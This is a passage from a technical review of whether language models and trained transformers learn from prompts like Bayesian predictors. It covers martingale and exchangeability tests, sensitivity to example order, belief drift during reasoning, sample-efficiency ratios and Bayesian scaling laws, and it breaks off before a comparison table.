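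*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) compares two kinds of rule that differ greatly in complexity. Half of the sequences used an arbitrary one-to-one matching of the numbers 0 to 15, and the other half used a *rotation*, which adds a fixed amount and wraps around after 15. Suppose a prompt shows 3 going to 8 and then 10 going to 15. The first pair is equally likely under both kinds of rule. Given that pair, a rotation must send 10 to 15, while an arbitrary matching does so with probability 1/15, so the odds are 15 to 1 for a rotation. A third pair that fits the same rotation multiplies the odds by 14, which raises the probability of a rotation to 0.995.

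A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned to make this comparison with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million weights had an error of 0.005 bits. Dalal and colleagues then renamed the 16 numbers at random in every sequence and put a key to the new names at the start. Renaming changes only the labels in an exact Bayesian forecast, but the small transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a transformer with 316 million weights had an error of 1.17 bits. A network trained only to read the key was always right, so reading it was not the obstacle. One trained to read the key and then add got 18.6% of answers right. When the new names stayed the same in all sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits.

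The random renaming did not hurt accuracy when the special rule was a pairing, in which A goes to B whenever B goes to A. The error was 0.009 bits. A network can check for a pairing by looking up where a symbol appeared earlier, which suits attention. The networks failed to learn rules that multiply by one number and add another (wrapping around after 16), even with ordinary numbers. The error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million weights and 1.12 with 25 million. Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer training or the gradual introduction of harder cases they had used with rotations, so these rules may still be learnable. The exact posterior is easy to write down for all of these rules, but a network matches it only if training finds a way to compute the statistic that the posterior depends on.

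### Why the results do not transfer directly to language models

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the prior. For a model trained on ordinary text, the prior is unknown, so it is hard to say what counts as an error.

Dalal and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they gave the pairing task to five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models generally became more certain with more examples, and their implied probability of a pairing moved in the right direction. But that probability was off by an average of 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.004 for the small transformer trained on the task. Measurement error could account for part of these differences, because the researchers saw only the five most likely tokens from some models and 20 sampled answers from others.

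The prior is the larger problem. The prompt said that the function was a one-to-one matching and did not mention pairings, but the scoring used a prior in which half of all such functions are pairings. In one of Dalal and colleagues' worked sequences, five examples favour a pairing by 244 to 1, so the posterior probability of a pairing under that prior is 0.996. A prior probability of one in a thousand would be reasonable for functions in ordinary text, and a model that used it should arrive at about 0.20. Its error would be scored as 0.8 even though it had applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

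Feder and Urbanke still extend their account to language models. They predict that a model will continue to incur extra loss from a mismatch between the prompt and its training text, however long the prompt is, and that it will adapt to a change partway through a prompt as slowly as a Bayesian who assumes that nothing changes. The second prediction is doubtful for text. Documents often change subject or quote other documents, so a prior that fits them would allow for changes, and a Bayesian with that prior would adapt faster. Feder and Urbanke also expect the correspondence to fail where training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, and much web text is not fresh because it repeats other text.

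## Whether a model's predictions fit together as one set of beliefs

The strongest evidence against the Bayesian account of language models does not depend on knowing their priors. It comes from tests of whether a model's forecasts agree with one another, as those of a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable must do under any prior. (Researchers often call these forecasts "beliefs", by which they mean only the probabilities a model gives or expresses.)

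### The martingale property on a coin

Take the learner with a uniform prior who has seen three heads and a tail, and so forecasts heads with probability 4/6. Suppose the learner now makes up the next flip by drawing it from that forecast, and then updates as if the flip were real. With probability 4/6 the made-up flip is heads and the forecast rises to 5/7. With probability 2/6 it is tails and the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

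$$\frac46\times\frac57 + \frac26\times\frac47 = \frac{28}{42} = \frac46$$

The made-up flip raises or lowers the forecast, but the average change is zero, as it should be, because a flip the learner invented contains no information about the coin. A quantity is a *martingale* if its expected future value equals its present value.

For a language model, the martingale property says that the model gives every later observation the same forecast as the next one:

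$$P(x_{n+k} = x \mid x_{1:n}) = P(x_{n+1} = x \mid x_{1:n}) \quad\text{for every } k \ge 1$$

If a learner's predictions are exchangeable, swapping the fifth and sixth flips never changes the probability of a sequence, so after four flips the learner must give the same forecast for both. Its forecast for the sixth flip is also the average of the forecasts it might make after seeing the fifth, weighted by how likely each is. The forecast for the fifth flip must therefore equal that average, as in the coin calculation.

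Falck, Wang and Holmes, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company asks a language model to simulate the other 50 many times and uses the simulations to decide whether to continue. If the simulated patients shift the model's forecasts on average, the company is acting on evidence that the model made up.

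### Testing six language models

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newest of which date from 2023. They used three kinds of data: coin flips with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7; draws from a normal distribution with variance 1; and records of whether patients had a fever and whether they had a disease. Every prompt stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed. After $n$ real observations, each model generated $m$ more, and the researchers usually repeated this 200 times.

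Their first statistic compares the two halves of the simulated sequences:

$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\Big(z^{(j)}_{n+i} - z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2}\Big)$$

Here $z^{(j)}_{n+i}$ is the $i$-th simulated observation in the $j$-th of $J$ sequences. If the martingale property holds, $T_1$ should be close to zero. A negative value for a coin means that heads become more common as the simulation goes on. The second statistic tests whether a simulated observation is as closely related to later ones as to the one right after it. Falck and colleagues ran the same simulation with an exact Bayesian predictor to find out how far each statistic could be from zero by chance alone. The predictor's prior hardly affected these limits. After 50 flips, replacing a uniform prior with Beta(1,11), which strongly favours tails, changed them by only about 0.0001.

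In the coin-flip tests, most models passed when the simulation was half as long as the real data, with GPT-4 the main exception. More models failed when the simulation was twice as long as the data. In a further test, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B received 100 flips and generated 1,000, and their forecasts kept drifting towards heads.

The long simulations are weaker evidence because a model has more chances to drift away from the task. If the chance of this is 1% at each step, the chance that it happens at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore mostly relied on short simulations and discarded outlying sequences. Even so, in the short bell-curve simulations with a mean of −1, every model they report except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records.

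GPT-3.5 had a different problem with the bell curve. Its simulated draws had a variance of 0.71, although the prompt gave the variance as 1. A Bayesian who is unsure of the mean must forecast a variance above 1, so no prior over the mean can produce a variance of 0.71.

A third statistic measures how much the average of a simulated sequence varies between simulations. This spread reflects uncertainty about the coin and should narrow at a known rate as real flips accumulate. GPT-3.5's spread was too narrow after a few flips, but it then narrowed too slowly and was wider than a Bayesian's after many flips. The narrow early spread would require a prior concentrated near the true bias, and such a prior makes the wide later spread harder to explain.

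GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall. They were also the only two models that had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. This fits the earlier point that the argument from log loss stops applying once developers train a model on something else, though the comparison covers only a few models. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences brought it closer to the martingale property, but it still failed some checks.

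### Shuffling the examples

Exchangeability also requires that reordering the examples in a prompt not change the forecast, but researchers have known since GPT-3 that it often does. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2021 one group saw GPT-3's accuracy vary by tens of percentage points with the order of the examples. Another group found that some orders reduced accuracy almost to chance.

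Li and colleagues compared the effect of reordering examples with that of replacing them. For each task, they made ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. Across 15 models, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 percentage points between orders of the same set and 2.25 points between different sets. This similarity is surprising under the Bayesian account, because replacing examples changes the evidence, while reordering independent examples doesn't.

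The typical effect of example order is much smaller than the extreme cases from 2021. In most model families, it was also smaller in larger models. In Qwen2.5, for example, it fell from 2.2 points for the smallest model to 1.2 for the largest tested. However, it was 2.3 points for GPT-5-nano, which was more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples. Li and colleagues did not test full-size frontier models.

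*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) treats the effect of example order as minor in its classification and regression tasks, where the standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the average loss. The paper predicts that order will matter more when the examples contain worked mathematical reasoning. Li and colleagues' results don't obviously support this, since the two mathematics benchmarks they report had a smaller spread across orders than any of their five classification tasks.

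### What a failed test shows

The forecaster who thinks that coins even themselves out, and so uses Laplace's rule with heads and tails swapped, fails the martingale test. After three heads and a tail, this forecaster gives heads a probability of 2/6. If the fifth flip is heads, the next forecast is 2/7, and if it is tails, 3/7. The forecast for the sixth flip, made before the fifth, is therefore

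$$\frac13\times\frac27+\frac23\times\frac37 = \frac{8}{21} \approx 0.381$$

That differs from the 0.333 for the fifth flip, so the test fails. But the forecasts don't contradict each other. The forecaster now gives the sixth flip a probability of 0.381, and the average of its forecasts for that flip after seeing the fifth is exactly 0.381.

Any model that generates text one token at a time is coherent in this way by construction. Multiplying its successive forecasts gives a single probability for every sequence, and its current probability for any fixed future event is the average of its later probabilities for that event. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, explain that the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends this to infinite sequences, so any rule for making the next forecast determines exactly one joint distribution.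 In their view, a forecaster who chooses such a rule directly is a Bayesian, whether or not the rule treats the data as exchangeable.

Falck and colleagues go too far when they write that a failing model does not follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". A model can fail just by forecasting later observations differently from how it forecasts the next one.

An exact Bayesian can also fail the exchangeability test if its prior allows the order of outcomes to matter. Suppose a learner thinks a sequence is equally likely to come from a fair coin or from a "sticky" source, which starts with heads or tails at random and then repeats its last outcome with probability 0.9. After heads, heads, tails, tails, Bayes' rule gives the sticky source a probability of 0.393, and the forecast for heads is 0.343. After heads, tails, heads, tails, which has the same counts, the sticky source's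 probability is 0.008 and the forecast is 0.497. The learner also fails the martingale test, because after the first sequence its forecast for heads is 0.343 on the next flip and 0.374 on the one after.

Text is much more like the sticky source than a coin, since the order of words and sentences carries most of the meaning. A model that had learned the right prior for text would therefore be sensitive to order in general. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) makes the same point formally, showing that de Finetti's theorem gives a transformer an implied prior over independent draws only if its forecasts are exchangeable in context.

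This defence has limits, because the prompts in the martingale tests described the data as independent, and a Bayesian reader who believed the prompt would have treated the data as exchangeable. Defenders could reply that supposedly random coin flips listed on the internet are often invented, and that people who invent flips tend to alternate too much, but this kind of reply could be used to excuse almost any result. Most of the theory of in-context learning specifies the latent tasks in advance as "independent draws with an unknown mean". If defenders of the Bayesian account do the same, these results refute that account for the models tested.

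### A forecaster that passes and still depends on order

Passing the martingale test doesn't make a forecaster exchangeable. Berti and colleagues' example is exponential smoothing, in which each new observation pulls the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards itself. For a coin, with $x=1$ for heads and 0 for tails, the rule is

$$f_{n+1} = q f_n + (1-q)\,x_{n+1}$$

If the learner draws the next flip from its own forecast, the expected value of $x_{n+1}$ is $f_n$. The expected new forecast is then $qf_n + (1-q)f_n = f_n$, so the martingale property holds exactly.

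The order still matters, because recent flips count for more. With $q=0.8$ and a starting forecast of 0.5, the forecast is 0.595 after three heads and then a tail, and 0.693 after a tail and then three heads.

Exponential smoothing lacks *stationarity*, which requires a pattern to be equally probable wherever it occurs in the sequence. This learner gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.300 on flips one and two but 0.308 on flips two and three. Berti and colleagues cite a theorem that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is stationary and has the martingale property.

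The learner also has a strange long-run belief that the test doesn't detect. Its predicted probability is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it must converge. But it moves a fifth of the way towards every new flip, so it can converge only to 0 or 1. If the learner simulates for long enough, every sequence eventually becomes all heads or all tails.

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, therefore impose both conditions from outside the model when they estimate how much of its uncertainty more data could remove. They shuffle the examples several times and average the resulting forecasts. They also add questions to the prompt, with answers the model makes up, and keep only the questions whose answers leave the forecast nearly unchanged on average. The resulting forecasts are closer to exchangeable, but they come from the whole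 procedure and tell us little about the model alone.

### Counting the cost in bits

The main reply to these tests also relies on averaging over orders. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) concede that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data, but argue that it is better to ask how much a model's violations increase its log loss. They call the total log loss over a sequence its *code length*, because it is the number of bits needed to transmit the sequence using the model's forecasts.

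When the data come from the Bayesian's own distribution, the decomposition from the argument about training loss makes a model's extra code length the sum of its average KL divergences from the Bayesian forecast. The new part concerns order. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q^g$ the model's forecast when the examples are in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q^g$ over orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J\ge 0$$

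$J$ is the price of using one arbitrary order when averaging was possible. For an exchangeable predictor it is zero.

Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.65 and a model gives 0.60 for half the orders and 0.70 for the other half. The average forecast is exactly right, so $J$ is the model's entire excess loss, and the ten-point difference between orders adds only 0.008 bits per prediction.

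Chlon and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between a model's forecasts for two random orders is at most twice the average KL divergence, measured with natural logarithms. Even a model that loses only 0.02 bits per prediction could therefore give forecasts that differ between orders by a root mean square of up to 17 percentage points.

Their measurements are about this size. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's extra loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011. With four possible symbols instead of two, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. On regression problems, Qwen2.5-7B's divergence was much larger, at 0.388 bits after 25 pairs of numbers and 0.131 after 100.

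Qwen2.5-7B forecasts coin flips well, but not nearly as well as a transformer can learn to. Up to 0.0145 of the 0.020 bits may come from Chlon and colleagues mixing each forecast with 1% of a uniform one to avoid probabilities near zero. At least 0.005 bits is therefore due to the model itself. By comparison, a Bayesian who has seen 256 flips loses only about 0.003 bits on the next flip by not knowing the bias, and Feder and Urbanke's small networks trained on coin flips had a total gap of less than 0.002 bits over 256 flips.

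Chlon and colleagues also checked whether a non-Bayesian rule would fit the models just as well. Forecasting with the observed proportion of heads fits much worse after a few flips, because it gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't happened yet. Laplace's rule fits about as well as their Bayesian reference, but it is also Bayesian, so the comparison rules out little besides raw frequencies.

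Chlon and colleagues also tested whether the order effects come from the separate position signal a transformer receives for each token. They kept Qwen2.5-7B's weights and prompt the same but restarted the position count at every example. The variance of its forecasts across orderings of the examples fell about 21-fold, while its loss rose slightly. In a control task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss by 0.77 bits. So the model needs the position signal when order is relevant, as it usually is in text, even though that signal also makes its forecasts depend on irrelevant order.

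On practical tasks, the benefit of averaging over several orders instead of using one varies widely. Averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.003 bits per question on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. When the prompt contained unordered pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

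The reply shows that a model can fail the test and still predict well. But it concedes much of the Bayesian account, because any good predictor, including one with a wrong prior, does nearly as well as a Bayesian in log loss. The reply also wouldn't reassure the drug company. Each new result from a real patient corrects the model's errors, but when the model simulates patients, it bases its next forecast on its own earlier outputs, including their errors.

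### Asking the same question repeatedly

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions, which are closer to what people usually ask language models than coin flips and bell curves are. The researchers told a model to answer the same question repeatedly, with all its previous answers in view. Its own answers give it no new information about the question, so its probabilities for the options should stay the same on average. Because there are only a few options, the researchers could read those probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples.

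For Llama-3.1-8B on questions of common sense, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this to a warm-up period, after which the model has reached its real belief. They found two ways to shorten it. One is to ask the question in the normal way up to five times and put those answers at the start of the list. The other is a fine-tuning loss that trains the model's early forecasts to match its later ones:

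$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\Big[H\big(\hat p^{(k_2)},\, \hat p^{(k_1)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat p^{(k)}$ is the estimated distribution of the answer $k$ steps ahead, and $H$ is the expected log loss of forecasting with the second distribution when outcomes follow the first. Training holds $\hat p^{(k_2)}$ fixed and adjusts only the earlier forecast. Both methods reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and combining them worked best.

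It is doubtful that the settled probabilities are the model's real belief. This table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on three sets of questions:

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal question, one answer | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers after five normal ones | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuned, after five normal ones | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

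Without the normal answers at the start, the probabilities settled on something much worse than the model's ordinary answer. Including them raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 50% to 78%. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' argument that the starting answers affect only how fast the process converges, not the belief it converges to on average. A simpler explanation is that the model partly copies the list it is given, so good answers at the start lead to good answers later. Copying can also produce stability by itself, as exponential smoothing does.

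Fine-tuning reduced overconfidence. The normal model was often nearly certain when it was wrong, and its average log loss on CommonsenseQA (with natural logarithms) was 3.04, compared with 0.79 for the fine-tuned model with five starting answers. But less drift did not always mean better calibration. On AI2-ARC, the fine-tuned model with one starting answer had a calibration error of 0.194, compared with 0.125 for the normal model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary for a Bayesian interpretation but doesn't ensure that probabilities match the facts.

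### Reasoning that moves in a predictable direction

For models that write out their reasoning, a related question is whether their initial probability for a claim predicts if the reasoning will raise or lower it. A Bayesian's initial probability shouldn't predict this. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim and expects to be 80% sure after thinking about it should already be 80% sure.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure this with a regression across many questions:

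$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{error}$$

The score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero for a Bayesian. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He et al. call *belief entrenchment*. With a slope of 0.1 and no average change at 0.5, a belief of 0.70 would grow to 0.82 after five steps of reasoning without any new evidence.

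They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling models to think critically barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 without the instruction to 0.072 with it. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 slopes differed reliably from zero.

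This result is consistent with the fact that a model's probability for a fixed future event, such as its final answer, cannot drift on average. To compute the score, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and rate how confident the text sounded. They did not measure the model's implied probability for its final answer, which is an average over all the reasoning it might write. The score therefore shows that the confidence a model expresses at the start differs predictably from the confidence it expresses later.

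Random errors by the judge can't explain the positive slopes. If GPT-4o happens to rate a starting belief too high, the belief will appear to fall afterwards, which lowers the slope. But a systematic effect could explain some of them, if models hedge at the beginning and state the same view more firmly at the end.

The forecasting results count against a more charitable reading, that models start out too cautious and reasoning rightly makes them more confident. He et al. compared setups by Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, on which always answering 50% earns 0.25. Setups with slopes near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with slopes around 0.04 did worse. If reasoning were correcting excessive caution, larger shifts should go with better forecasts. However, the researchers only compared setups and did not reduce entrenchment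 in a model to see whether its forecasts improved. They could not establish the same link for decisions about papers, which they attributed to noise in acceptance decisions.

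## How many examples a model needs compared with the best possible learner

A model whose predictions are inconsistent with one another may still learn quickly from its prompt. To measure how quickly, researchers count the examples it needs to reach a given loss and divide by the number an exact Bayesian predictor would need. Bayesian theory predicts how many the exact predictor would need, which depends on whether the latent tasks are discrete or vary continuously.

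### Picking a task from a list

Suppose there are two candidate tasks, the right one $\theta^*$ and a rival $\theta'$. If we take logarithms of Bayes' rule, the evidence from independent examples adds up:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\theta^*\mid x_{1:n})}{P(\theta'\mid x_{1:n})} = \log_2 \frac{P(\theta^*)}{P(\theta')} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{P(x_i\mid\theta^*)}{P(x_i\mid\theta')}$$

Each example adds $\mathrm{KL}(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta')$ bits of evidence, on average, for the right task $\theta^*$ over the alternative $\theta'$. If the prior odds of the right task are 1 to 1,024 and each example adds exactly one bit, the odds double with every example. The probability of the right task is then 3% after five examples, 50% after ten and 97% after fifteen. The learning curve is therefore S-shaped, and a test with five examples would be a poor predictor of performance with fifteen.

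Making the right task a thousand times less likely in advance adds only ten examples to the number needed, while halving the information in each example doubles that number.

Some tasks are very hard to tell apart. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, each flip gives an average of 1.2 bits of evidence against a probability of 0.2, but only 0.010 bits against 0.75. Overcoming prior odds of 1 to 1,024 would take about eight flips in the first case and about a thousand in the second. Confusing similar tasks also adds little to the loss. Forecasting 0.75 for the 0.8 coin adds only 0.010 bits per flip on average, because the same KL divergence measures both the evidence and the added loss.

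### Estimating an unknown quantity

When a coin could have any bias, some rivals are always too close to the truth to rule out, and excess loss falls gradually. After $n$ flips of a coin with bias $p$, the squared error of the estimated bias is about $p(1-p)/n$ on average. A forecast that is off by a small amount $\delta$ has an excess loss of about $\delta^2/(2p(1-p)\ln 2)$ bits. Putting the two together gives

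$$\text{excess loss} \approx \frac{1}{2n\ln 2} \approx \frac{0.72}{n}\ \text{bits}$$

With $d$ unknown numbers instead of one, the excess loss after $n$ examples is about $0.72\,d/n$, so halving it takes twice as many examples.

The approximation assumes long sequences and ignores any help from the prior, but it works well even for fairly complicated sources. Feder and Urbanke's source of paired symbols has 112 unknown numbers, so the formula predicts an excess loss of 0.1 bits after about 810 tokens. With uniform priors on the transition probabilities, the exact predictor reached that level by token 725.

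### What pretraining can supply in advance

These calculations assume that the learner already knows the distribution of tasks. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, drop this assumption. They consider an ideal Bayesian learner that reads $M$ documents of $T$ tokens each. Every document $D_m$ has its own latent task $\theta_m$, drawn from a distribution whose parameters $\psi$ the learner also has to work out. The learner's average loss per token is exactly

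$$\underbrace{\frac{H(D_{1:M}\mid\theta_{1:M})}{MT}}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\frac{I(D_{1:M};\psi)}{MT}}_{\text{learning the task distribution}} + \underbrace{\frac{I(D_m;\theta_m\mid\psi)}{T}}_{\text{learning the present task}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that the documents reveal about the quantity after the semicolon. The result doesn't require the tokens in a document to be independent.

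Suppose the documents contain a total of 1,000 bits of information about the task distribution, and identifying each document's task takes ten bits. With 10,000 documents of 100 tokens each, learning the distribution adds 0.001 bits per token to the average loss, and identifying the task adds 0.1. Adding more documents reduces the first amount but not the second.

This explains how a few examples can be enough for a very complicated task. In one of Jeon and colleagues' cases, each task is a large transformer, and each document comes from one of $N$ of them. Learning their weights takes a great deal of data, but this happens in pretraining. Given a new prompt, the model only has to identify which transformer produced it. Not knowing this in advance adds at most $\log_2(N)/\tau$ bits per token to the average loss over a prompt of $\tau$ tokens. With a million tasks and 100 tokens, that is at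 most about 0.2 bits per token. Similarly, a model that has already learned French from a huge amount of text needs very little text to recognise a request for French.

The result describes an ideal learner, not a trained network, and it requires the prompt to come from the same distribution of tasks as the documents. The bound is also weak for short prompts: with a million tasks and five tokens, it allows an excess loss of four bits per token. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) object that such bounds give almost no information about prompts with few examples, and that other sensible learning methods behave the same way as the number of examples grows. They instead counted how many examples trained transformers need.

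### Counting the examples a transformer needs

In Joo and Klabjan's experiment, each prompt contains noisy points from a curve. The curve is the sum of a constant and $m$ pairs of sine and cosine waves with random heights, where $m$ is a whole number drawn from 1 to 10. The exact predictor uses ridge regression to fit a curve for each possible $m$, then averages the ten predictions, weighted by the posterior probability of each $m$. Joo and Klabjan trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each of nine combinations of noise level and wave height. Training prompts had 50 examples, and test prompts had up to 100.

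Their *performance ratio* for a target error $r$ is

$$R(r) = \frac{N_{\text{transformer}}(r)}{N_{\text{Bayes}}(r)}$$

where $N(r)$ is the smallest number of examples at which a predictor's expected squared error is no more than $r$. The same target could be easy in one setting and impossible in a noisier one. They therefore ranked the errors the transformer achieved at different prompt lengths in each setting, and took their targets from that ranking.

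On average, the transformer needed at most 1.1 times as many examples as the exact predictor to reach targets up to the 30th percentile, which took about 19 examples. The ratio rose to about 1.2 at the 70th percentile and 1.45 at the 99th. Every target was an error the transformer had reached, so these ratios leave out any target it could not reach.

Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformers with standard statistical methods that choose a single value of $m$. The transformers did better with few examples, when it is risky to commit to one value, but worse with many. For the most demanding targets, they fell short in about a fifth of cases even with three times as many examples as the best method needed. Their predictions stopped getting closer to the exact ones after a few examples, whereas those of some of the simpler methods kept getting closer.

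### How a small gap becomes a large ratio

These ratios may seem hard to reconcile with the tiny gaps that other researchers have measured between trained transformers and exact predictors. But a small, constant gap can produce a large ratio. Suppose the exact predictor's excess loss after $t$ examples is $c/t$, and the model's is $c/t + g$. The exact predictor reaches the model's loss after $c/(c/t+g)$ examples, so the ratio is

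$$\frac{t}{c/(c/t+g)} = 1 + \frac{g\,t}{c}$$

With $c=5$ and a gap of 0.005, the ratio grows like this:

| Examples the model has seen | Model's excess loss | Examples the exact predictor needs for the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.255 | 19.6 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 91 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 0.015 | 333 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.0075 | 667 | 3.0 |

The model's forecasts are equally close to the exact ones in every row. The ratio rises because later examples improve the exact forecast less, so it takes more of them to make up for the same gap. The model's excess loss never falls below 0.005, however many examples it is given.

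If the exact predictor's excess loss falls as $1/t$, this ratio equals the model's excess loss divided by the exact predictor's, so we can estimate it from Feder and Urbanke's gaps. After 1,024 tokens from the source with a secret assignment of symbols to pairs, the estimated ratio was about 1.05 for their eight-layer networks and about 1.5 for the better of their two four-layer networks.

A small gap in error also becomes a larger gap in examples when a prompt describes the task in words. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), a description removed 98.6% of the error for trained networks and 99.0% for the exact predictor, but it was worth 17.8 examples to the networks and 20.8 to the exact predictor.

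### Is the decline inherent?

Joo and Klabjan conclude that declining efficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. They prove that if the gap never falls below some positive constant beyond a certain prompt length, the number of extra examples must grow as the target gets stricter, apart from some unlikely exceptions. This generalizes the calculation above. However, the theorem assumes that the gap has a floor, and the main question is whether it does.

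Joo and Klabjan's evidence for a floor comes from their own transformers, which had trained only on prompts of 50 examples. At 50 examples, which corresponds to about the 60th percentile of their targets, the ratio was still no more than about 1.2. Most of the rise to 1.45 therefore comes from prompts longer than any the transformers had trained on. They reply that the error curves show no visible break at 50 examples except in two of the noisier settings, and that efficiency had started to decline before that point. Both points are fair, but they support a modest decline within the training range, not a ratio near 1.5.

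In one of the nine settings, Joo and Klabjan also trained transformers on prompts of 100 and 200 examples. The gap on long prompts shrank considerably, and larger transformers also had smaller gaps. The gap did not disappear in either case, which they take as support for their view. But a smaller gap postpones the decline. In the example above, reducing the gap from 0.005 to 0.001 means the ratio reaches 1.5 after 2,500 examples instead of 500.

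Feder and Urbanke tested networks on sequences no longer than those in training and found no such decline. For the source with a fixed assignment of symbols to pairs, they recorded when a two-layer network and the exact predictor first reached an excess loss of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits in each of four settings. In six of the twelve comparisons, both reached the target at the same tested length. In the other six, the network needed the next tested length, which was about 1.2 times as many tokens. It needed these extra tokens in three of the four settings for the 0.5-bit target and in two of the four for the 0.1-bit target, which took the network between 512 and 862 tokens. The tested lengths are too far apart to detect a small trend, but close enough to detect a rise in this ratio to 1.5.

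Joo and Klabjan also argue that reducing the gap much further would take exponentially more data or computing power. This did not hold for the source with a secret assignment, where an eight-layer network's gap after 1,024 tokens was about 40 times smaller than a two-layer network's. The larger network had about 48 times as many weights and the same amount of training data.

Every network of finite size probably has some floor, and if so, its ratio must eventually grow without limit. But training can lower the floor a great deal, so the ratio of 1.45 describes these transformers at these prompt lengths, not in-context learning in general.

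### Fitting the learning curves of pretrained models

For most tasks that people give language models, nobody can compute the exact predictor's learning curve. Coin flips are an exception, if we take the uniform prior as the standard. In Chlon and colleagues' coin test, Qwen2.5-7B's loss after 256 flips was 0.005 to 0.020 bits higher than the exact predictor's. By the $0.72/n$ rule, its forecasts were then about as good as the exact predictor's after 30 to 90 flips, so the model needed roughly three to eight times as many flips.

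For natural tasks, one can instead fit a Bayesian learning curve to the model's results. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive such a curve from the assumption that all the examples in a prompt are equally informative. After $n$ examples, the probability of the next correct example is

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_-\,P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_-\,P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

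$P_+$ is the probability of a correct example under the right task, and $P_-$ is its probability under the alternatives. The priors on the right task and the alternatives are $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$. The formula averages $P_+$ and $P_-$, weighted by the posterior. The *efficiency coefficient* $K$ sets how much each example counts, since examples can contain many tokens and differ in how informative they are.

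If $P_+=0.8$, $P_-=0.4$, $K=1$ and the prior odds are 1 to 1,024, each example doubles the odds. The probability of a correct example starts at 0.40, reaches 0.60 after ten examples and 0.79 after fifteen, and levels off at 0.80. With $K=0.5$, reaching 0.60 would take twenty examples.

Arora and colleagues fit these quantities jointly by minimising the squared difference between the curve and the probabilities a model gives at each prompt length. Roughly, the start and end of the curve determine $P_-$ and $P_+$, while its position and steepness determine the prior and $K$. When they fit curves for several tasks at once, the tasks share one value of $K$, and each task has a single value of $P_-$ for all the alternatives.

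They compared this law with a power law, in which the loss falls as $Cn^{-\alpha}+E$, and with two more flexible curves. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average probability. The first two columns are for transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset from Xie and colleagues. The last column is for seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights.

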